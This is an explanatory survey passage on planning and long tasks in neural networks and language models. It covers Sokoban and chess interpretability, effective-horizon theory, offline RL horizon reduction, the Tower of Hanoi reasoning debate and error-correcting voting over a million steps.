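Before looking for plans inside the network, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) defined planning in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. To plan, an agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose its actions accordingly. An agent with good habits may make the same moves without meeting the first two conditions.

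They trained linear decoders, also called probes, on the network's activity at each square. One probe predicts whether a box will later leave that square and in which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will later step onto the square and from which side. The right answers depend on how the agent plays the rest of the level, and a probe with only 32 inputs and 160 parameters is unlikely to work that out itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the network's activity.

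Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first formed a direct but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are only illustrations.

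The probe results also support the explanation for pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues found that plans were less accurate than usual when a cycle began, and then gained accuracy about 60% faster than at comparable moments without a cycle.

To test whether the map controls the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the network's activity to mark the short route as "never" and to point towards the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits and after random edits of similar size.

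| Edited layer | Agent walks the long way | With random edits | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone. The levels were simple and handmade, but Taufeeque and colleagues got a similar result on standard hard levels. Editing the planned direction of a box produced the intended push 49% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. In many of the failures, the intended push would have made the level unsolvable.

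### How the Sokoban network builds a route

A network could have a plan without comparing it with other plans. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. In 2024 they found no clear evidence of search, but they had low confidence in this result.

A later analysis of the network's weights, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found something closer to search. It found that 59 of the 96 grids of numbers, called channels, that make up the network's internal activity store planned paths. For example, one is active on squares from which a box will later move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the other 37. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen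 path channels lowered it by 41.3 points.

The network starts a path by activating squares next to a box or target. Its weights then pass this activity from square to square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, favouring straight lines but allowing turns. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. If a path reaches a dead end, the same weights perform a kind of backtracking by carrying this negative activity back along the path, which erases the last few steps so that another route can form.

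When two routes lead away from the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. After the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

The network considers alternative routes and chooses between them, but it evaluates them crudely. It usually picks a shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner, and it does not appear to calculate each route's length. This may not meet the strict definition of search, but it is much more than a habit, because the same mechanism builds routes one step at a time wherever the boxes and walls are. The researchers also used their understanding of this mechanism to extend the network's abilities. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

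### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in a single forward pass. Even without search, its rating on the website Lichess is above 2600.

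A network could find many good moves without looking ahead, for example by recognising an arrangement of pieces that lets a knight attack two of them at once. Jenner and colleagues therefore selected puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. Their results show that Leela can look ahead in such positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

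In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

The researchers used activation patching, copying the network's activity on a slightly altered position into its processing of the original one. Replacing the layer 10 activity for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Measured in log odds, this was more than three times the largest effect for any unrelated square.

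They also found an attention head that carries information from this square to the square where the first move lands. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 18%. Other heads follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Blocking the heads that show what a piece could do after the third move had an effect at least that large in 60% of the puzzles tested.

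Finally, they trained a probe to predict the best move two turns ahead. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solved and that had a single best line, so we can't expect the same accuracy in ordinary play. These puzzles also contain unusually many sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when the pawn captures the knight. The evidence of look-ahead was weaker in the rest.

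### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to the fifth and seventh moves. The first move is the one Leela is about to make, so the seventh comes three of its own turns later. Probes predicted the seventh move's destination square more accurately than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was still low. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found also seems to carry information back from later moves.

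Cruz also examined 609 positions with two about equally good lines of play. Disturbing the activity for the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is what we would expect if Leela evaluates both lines.

But different attention heads matter in different kinds of position, such as those with and without a checkmate. Cruz can't rule out that Leela relies on sophisticated pattern matching. It may have learned many tactical patterns that each include a few future moves, along with ways to combine them. The evidence for a general planning method is stronger in Sokoban, where researchers can trace how the weights extend and erase a route.

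### Good moves that Leela finds and then rejects

Even when a network looks ahead correctly, a habit can determine its final choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a version of the logit lens to see which move Leela would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move was Leela's first choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end.

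Some of these could be lucky guesses, since early layers favour captures and most of the winning moves are captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three tests of look-ahead on these puzzles. The results were similar, though editing the activity had somewhat smaller effects. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved.

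The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favour safe moves, which are often sensible in ordinary games. When Sandmann and colleagues edited Leela's activity to reduce its emphasis on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

This doesn't prove that a preference for safety caused every failure. In a general set of puzzles, the same edit also let Leela solve about a third of the puzzles where no layer had found the answer. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so making Leela bolder could help even when there is no good line to recover. Still, the results show that a network can look ahead and still fail to play a winning move.

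The late layers are also essential to Leela's strength. In a tournament between versions that chose their move at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, while the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1670.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model may also prepare for a later word before reaching it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model followed it with the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word without much forethought.

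Instead, the researchers found that a feature for words that rhyme with "it" was already active at the start of the second line. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can link to a concept. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "jaguar" when they suppressed this feature and in "habit" when they suppressed only "rabbit". As in Sokoban, editing the representation of a future step changed what the model did.

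Planning a rhyming line involves preparing both the rhyme and the words that lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore require a plan both to cause the later word and to shape the text before it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, rather than "a". In models that plan, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that cause the model to choose "an".

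Information about a later word is not enough to meet this standard. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a model where a probe can read the upcoming rhyme from places where replacing the activity changes it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of internal planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use. These results don't show how far ahead the much larger models of late 2026 plan.

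### Recurrence, depth and training

The Sokoban experiments show that recurrence helps only in networks with a suitable design. The table gives the share of new levels different networks solved in the comparison by Guez and colleagues.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three grid-shaped recurrent layers, run three times | 80% | 99% |
| Deep feed-forward network (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
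| Network that simulates future positions with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without the grid layout | 5% | 74% |

The feed-forward network nearly caught up, so recurrence mainly made learning faster. Adding different layers can partly replace repeating the same ones. On medium-difficulty levels, a network with nine different layers, each run once per move, learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94%, compared with 91.5% for three layers run three times. Both versions kept their activity between moves, so neither was purely feed-forward. Running one layer nine times worked less well. Leela has no recurrence, so its look-ahead has to fit into 15 layers.

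The variety of the training levels also mattered. When Guez and colleagues trained their main network on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller network with a single layer that ran only once, the gap was 33.5 points. With only 1,000 levels, networks did worse even on the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large collection of levels provides a natural curriculum.

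The Sokoban network learned only from rewards, while Leela learned to predict moves chosen by a search program that used an earlier version of the network. A network can therefore learn to plan without imitating search, though imitation may have encouraged look-ahead in Leela. It is less clear how much Sokoban's irreversible moves matter. Guez and colleagues did not compare Sokoban with an otherwise identical game in which the player can also pull boxes, and Bush and colleagues leave the role of the environment to future work.

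## How far ahead a learner has to look

Thinking several moves ahead helps in Sokoban and chess, but not every long task requires it. Imagine a corridor where every step is a choice between two doors. The wrong door leads to another corridor that looks the same but contains no rewards. If there is a reward behind every right door, a learner can find the right doors one at a time, however long the corridor is. If the only reward is behind the last right door, even a corridor with ten choices is difficult, because only one of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences earns a reward.

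### The effective horizon

An earlier paper, *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023), quantifies this difference with a measure based on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). To choose its first action, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions m times, acting at random after each sequence until the end. It averages the total reward for each sequence and keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average. It then repeats the process for each later action.

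For a task with T steps and A possible actions at each step, this takes T²A^k m steps of practice. Since m equals A^(log_A m), one can write the total as T²A^H, where

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k).

Here m_k is the smallest number of random attempts with which GORP finds the best behaviour at least half the time. The effective horizon, H, combines how many steps the learner has to search exhaustively with how much random play it needs to judge what comes afterwards.

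In the corridor with a reward behind every right door, GORP needs one attempt per door, because the right door earns at least one reward and the wrong door earns none, so H is 1 + log₂ 1 = 1. When the only reward is at the end of ten doors, random play after a correct first choice chooses the other nine correctly once in 512 attempts on average. GORP then needs about 250 attempts per door, so H is about 1 + log₂ 250, or 9.

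| Corridor | Effective horizon | Steps of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 doors, a reward for each right door | 1 | 20,000 |
| 100 doors, the same rewards but all at the end | 1 | 20,000 |
| 10 doors, one reward for getting all of them right | about 9 | about 50,000 |
| 100 doors, one reward for getting all of them right | about 99 | more than 10³³ |

The second row shows that delay alone does not hurt learning here. A learner that receives all its rewards at the end can still tell that one first door leads to a higher total than the other. The difficulty comes from giving no reward for a partly correct sequence, much as in the parity problem.

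### Predicting where deep reinforcement learning works

To test the measure, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan collected 155 deterministic environments, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. These were Atari games, levels from a set of generated games called Procgen, and small grid mazes, each with a limit of between 10 and 200 steps. A program listed every state each environment could reach, so they could calculate exactly how good each action was. They trained two standard neural-network learners, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment.

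In 104 of the 155 environments, a player could play optimally by always choosing the action with the highest average reward under random play. PPO solved 80 of these, but only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon also gave an estimate, T²A^H, of how much training the networks needed. The rank correlation between this estimate and the actual number of training steps was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. The best-correlated earlier measure, which ignores rewards beyond a fixed planning window, had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58. For PPO, that measure's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 110,000, compared with 31 for estimates based on the effective horizon.

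The new measure had a less clear advantage in predicting whether a network would succeed at all. It was right in 86% of environments for both PPO and DQN, while the best earlier measures were right in 75% for PPO and 85% for DQN. These figures are somewhat inflated because Laidlaw and colleagues used the cut-off that worked best on the same environments.

The original measure applies only to deterministic environments, and calculating it usually requires a complete map of the environment. It also doesn't account for generalisation, such as when a network learns from one door how to recognise the next.

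Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) later dealt with part of this problem in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They made the same environments unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. They replaced GORP's averages with a neural network that estimates the value of actions in states it may never have visited. The new algorithm, SQIRL, solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none where both failed.

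This is good evidence that ordinary deep reinforcement learning often succeeds because a little search and random play are enough. But SQIRL used settings tuned separately for each environment and still failed to solve many that PPO solved, so PPO's success must also depend on something else.

### When more data doesn't help

A learner can fail on a long task even when its data contains everything it needs. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, where the learner works from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try anything new. The study used four difficult simulated robot tasks: arranging eight cubes, solving two button puzzles and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The largest datasets had a billion steps, a thousand times the usual size.

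None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Making the network 35 times larger didn't solve the problem. The same methods could handle versions with fewer objects using data from the same kind of recording program, so poor data is unlikely to explain the failures.

Park and colleagues blame much of the failure on how these methods learn values. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there. Many methods estimate it by adding the next reward to their estimate for the next state. If the next state's estimate is wrong, the error carries into the current state's estimate, and then into those of earlier states.

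A multi-step return uses n recorded rewards before it relies on another estimate:

value(s_t) = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_(t+n−1) + value(s_(t+n)).

Suppose a goal is 4,096 steps away, each step subtracts one point from the score, and every use of an estimate adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction. With one-step returns, the estimate at the start depends on a chain of 4,096 updates and is wrong by about 410 points. With 64-step returns, the chain has 64 updates and the error is 6.4 points. If one route is 20 steps shorter than another, the 410-point error could easily hide the difference.

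Park and colleagues tested this with a combination lock, a task much like the corridor with one final goal. A right action moves the learner forward and a wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared one-step and 64-step versions of DQN on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the locks got longer. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Errors building up along the chain would produce this pattern. Larger networks and different learning rates helped little or not at all.

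### Subgoals

Even with perfect values, a network still has to learn which action to take for each combination of current state and distant goal. In a large maze, the right first step can depend on the whole layout. A subgoal policy divides this job between two networks, one that chooses an intermediate state to aim for and one that chooses the actions to get there. With subgoals 64 steps apart, a route of 4,096 steps becomes 64 choices of subgoal, each followed by 64 actions.

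In the robot experiments, multi-step returns substantially improved results on many of the tasks. Subgoals helped on a different set of tasks, including the one with eight cubes. Park and colleagues combined the two in SHARSA, a method that proposes several subgoals and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all.

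The comparison of one-step and multi-step returns is especially convincing because the networks and training objectives were otherwise the same. But multi-step returns judge an action partly by what the recorded agent did over the next n steps, so a good action looks bad if the agent then acted poorly. Shorter segments can also hide the reason for an action. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data. For example, no ten-step segment can show why an agent should pick up a key it will need 30 steps later.

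Another approach is to build long estimates out of shorter ones. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, estimate the distance between two states by joining two shorter routes through a state in between. If each round doubles the distance covered, a path of 4,096 (2^12) steps needs only 12 rounds. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports more precise long-range values when the learner also learns the short segments first. The doubling curriculum for hidden permutations works similarly.

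### Planning with an inaccurate model

The learner described so far does not use a model of the world to predict what its actions will do. A learner with such a model can look further ahead just by running more predictions, but this can make its decisions worse.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained this as a form of overfitting. They controlled the planning horizon with a discount factor γ, which reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay. A common estimate of the horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 gives about 10 steps and γ = 0.99 about 100.

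When the discount factor γ is 0, the planner considers only the immediate reward, so errors in its predictions of later states can't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on what the model predicts. A world with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies, and under mild conditions at least 256 of them could be optimal at a high enough γ. With little data, the planner may choose a policy that is best only in its faulty model.

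The task itself has a fixed discount factor, γ_eval. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with a smaller γ is at most

R_max (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) √(log(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n).

R_max is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the learner has observed each action in each state. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and the second is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model. If γ_eval is 0.99, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the first term from 90 R_max to zero but makes the second at least 100 times larger, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on n.

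Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 small random worlds with a γ_eval of 0.99. The best γ for planning was well below 0.99 on average, and it rose as they added data. They also tested a search program with an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulated games. An intermediate search depth always gave the best score, and the best depth increased with the number of games. Having too few simulations therefore has a similar effect to having too little data.

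*HaM-World* (2026) shows the same trade-off with neural networks. The system learns a model of four simulated control tasks and uses it to plan. Its best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, its scores on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at its usual setting of six.

### How long a plan has to hold together

These results suggest that a detailed plan often needs to last only until the agent can check its progress. HaM-World observes the actual situation and replans after every action, so it can complete a long task with six-step plans. Subgoals help in a similar way, because the agent needs to plan in detail only as far as the next one.

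Subgoals don't remove the need to look ahead. In Sokoban, the first push can make a level unsolvable in a way that only shows many moves later. If the first decision has no effect that matters until step 500, some part of the system has to connect the decision to that effect, although it can leave out most of the steps in between. A coarse plan may therefore have to cover the whole task even when every detailed plan is short.

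### Pretrained language models

The effective horizon is usually calculated for a learner that starts with random play. A pretrained language model starts with much better guesses, so it can reach the final reward often enough to learn from it. If the model picks the right door 90% of the time, it completes the ten-door corridor in 35% of attempts, compared with about 0.1% for random play. If it picks the right door 99% of the time, it completes 100 doors in 37% of attempts.

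GORP can also use a pretrained policy instead of random play, which changes the effective horizon, H. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tested this with PPO in 82 environments and found that the new H accurately predicted how pretraining changed the amount of practice needed. The required look-ahead therefore depends on the learner as well as the task. This helps explain why the starting success rate matters so much when language models learn from outcome rewards. It also means that pretraining can make the problem harder if the model strongly prefers a wrong action.

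*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proved that the random-play rule always works in principle for a simplified version of mathematical reasoning, in which each token leads to a new state, paths never rejoin after they split, and the final answer is either right or wrong. A token's value under random play is then the chance that random tokens after it produce a right answer. If a right answer is still possible, some token has a value above zero, so choosing the token with the highest value always keeps a right answer possible.

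Even with the proof, these values can be hard to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random play would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts on average. The practical method of He and colleagues therefore represents the values with the weights of a pretrained model. Its good results on competition maths thus don't show that random play alone would be enough.

The evidence on accumulating errors may also apply poorly to language models. Park, Frans and colleagues point out that next-token prediction doesn't build its training targets from the model's own estimates. GRPO also avoids accumulating errors this way, because it compares the rewards of whole answers.

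Allowing language-model agents more actions per attempt has had mixed effects in studies. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a fixed limit of 20 steps slowed learning at first, but agents trained this way did better on complex websites that required exploration. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that longer limits helped on AppWorld, where tasks involve several apps, but hurt performance and made training unstable on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. *Long-MDR* (2026) compromises by starting with a short limit and later raising it to 75 turns for its research agent. These limits cap how long an agent may act, so they don't measure how far ahead it needs to look.

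Language models can fail at a task that requires almost no look-ahead. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to find a path between two points in a network of links. They measured look-ahead as the number of rounds of search needed to identify the right next point. Earlier path-finding problems had an average look-ahead of at most about 1.8, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 solved 99% and 96% of them. On harder problems, the accuracy of reasoning models dropped abruptly. Rameshkumar and colleagues also report sharp failures on long chains with no branches, where look-ahead is always 1 because the models have no route to choose and only have to keep following the links.

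## Long puzzles in which every step is easy

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest of n disks can move, the n − 1 disks above it have to move to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again, onto the largest disk. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

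A player who knows the method doesn't need to look ahead. On every other move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Each added disk makes the solution longer, but the steps stay easy.

### The reported collapse and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed with about eight or more. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 of 1,023. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although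 they were well below their limit on output length. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

Their most surprising result was that putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. They found the same on Checkers Jumping, where n red and n blue checkers have to swap sides by sliding into a single gap or jumping over a checker of the other colour. But the method they supplied for that puzzle tries moves and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still had to search. Their method for Tower of Hanoi requires no search, but it breaks the puzzle into smaller puzzles nested inside each other, and the model has to keep track of all the unfinished ones. With the alternating rule, the model has to keep track of only the last move and the current position.

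Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, correctly objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases, but reply that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. However, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, and struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The River Crossing failures are therefore better evidence about particular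 models than about reasoning models in general.

Lawsen also argued that models run out of space. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 disks but not with 13. This was a fair objection to the largest puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues have also removed, but it does not explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short. Stopping early could explain why they write less, but not why they make a wrong move a fifth of the way through.

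Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Their answers were nearly always right, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a textbook example, so the models may have recalled it from training. Even so, they could evidently produce the method, so the original results are weak evidence of a failure to plan.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the space explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. It still failed on puzzles with about eight or more disks. This rules out a lack of space for that model, but it doesn't show that the model knew what to do and made slips in doing it. The prompts closely followed the original ones, which gave no method, so the model had to work out how to continue from a half-finished position at each new request. When two copies of the model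 took turns and discussed their moves, they did worse and often cycled between the same positions.

The claim holds only in a narrower form. Leading models of early 2025 could not reliably write out 255 correct moves, even though they could write a program that does so. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a failure of execution, because the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they make a mistake.

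### How step accuracy limits length

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. It completes H steps with probability p^H. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length and usually set s to 50%.

| Step accuracy | Steps completed without error half the time |
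|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 |

To solve Tower of Hanoi half the time with ten disks, a model needs an accuracy of about 99.93% per move. With twenty disks, it can make only about one error per 1.5 million moves.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same reasoning to argue that language models are bound to fail on long outputs, because their errors compound. Sinha and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. Progress could therefore seem to slow on short tests while the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps growing exponentially.

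Both conclusions depend on the assumptions that step accuracy stays constant throughout the task, that errors are independent of one another, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

The Tower of Hanoi results don't fit these assumptions well. With a constant error rate, a model that solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time should solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. Instead, accuracy collapsed. Unlucky random choices don't fully explain the errors either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, it failed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it still solved 18% of these puzzles.

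### Errors that lead to more errors

To test execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All but the smallest models tested had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without thinking first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones even when both could do a single step almost perfectly, so a test of single steps would have missed most of the difference between them.

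Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline doesn't just reflect earlier errors carried into later totals. One possible reason is that the conversation gets longer. Another is that language models learn to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

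They separated these explanations by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Because the conversations were equally long, this is strong evidence that the errors themselves caused the further drop. Larger models were not less vulnerable to the effect of errors.

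Models that think before each answer did not show this effect. Thinking also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These figures are from 2025. The steps are additions, so the figures don't translate directly into puzzle moves.

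The results support the view that models can have a plan and still fail to carry it out. But self-conditioning cannot fully explain the collapse in Tower of Hanoi, because the models that collapsed there were thinking models. R1's limit of just over 100 additions may be more relevant, since solving the puzzle with eight disks takes 255 moves.

### A million moves by splitting and voting

If a model gets worse as its own output accumulates, one remedy is to make a new call for each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with MAKER, a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. Each call gives the language model the rules, the alternating method, the previous move and the current position. The model returns one move and the resulting position, which go into the next call.

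Even after the task is split, 99.9% accuracy per step would produce about a thousand errors over a million steps. MAKER therefore keeps generating answers for each step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

To see how much this helps, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always makes the same mistake. This is the worst case, because different mistakes would split the wrong votes. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, that particular sequence of votes has probability p^(k+j) (1 − p)^j. Exchanging right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j (1 − p)^(k+j). The wrong win is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k, whatever the value of j. The chance of choosing the right answer is therefore

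1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and the chance of getting all T steps right is this number to the power of T. The table applies the formula to the 1,048,575 moves for twenty disks.

| Step accuracy | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When p is 99%, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. A task 99 times longer therefore needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the task's length.

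Voting works this well only because each vote covers one move. At a step accuracy of 99.9%, a complete ten-disk solution is right about 36% of the time, but a complete twenty-disk solution is essentially never right. Voting on complete twenty-disk solutions would therefore fail however many the model wrote, because none would be correct.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small model that does not generate reasoning before answering, and required a three-vote lead for each move. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They chose it by testing several models on a sample of steps and estimating the cost of the whole run. The error rate per step hardly changed with the number of disks, which was very different from when models wrote out the whole solution.

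The voting formula also assumes that errors are independent, which was only partly true. With an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, the first two answers should both be wrong on only about one of the million steps. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues accepted every answer they could read. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Both are signs that an answer is unreliable. Answers of more than about 700 tokens, for example, were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where the model repeatedly failed.

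One step still took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and on this step the model often mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one. The correct move eventually won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more votes. But if this misreading had been slightly more common than the correct reading, more voting would have made the wrong move almost certain.

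This is impressive evidence that errors do not have to compound, since MAKER corrects most of them before they can affect the next step. But it is evidence only about execution, because the researchers supplied the method and divided the problem into steps. In a small further experiment, the same model also had to divide the problems itself, with voting on each proposed division. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got about 95% of six-digit problems right, which is promising but far from planning a million steps.

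### When a few steps are hard

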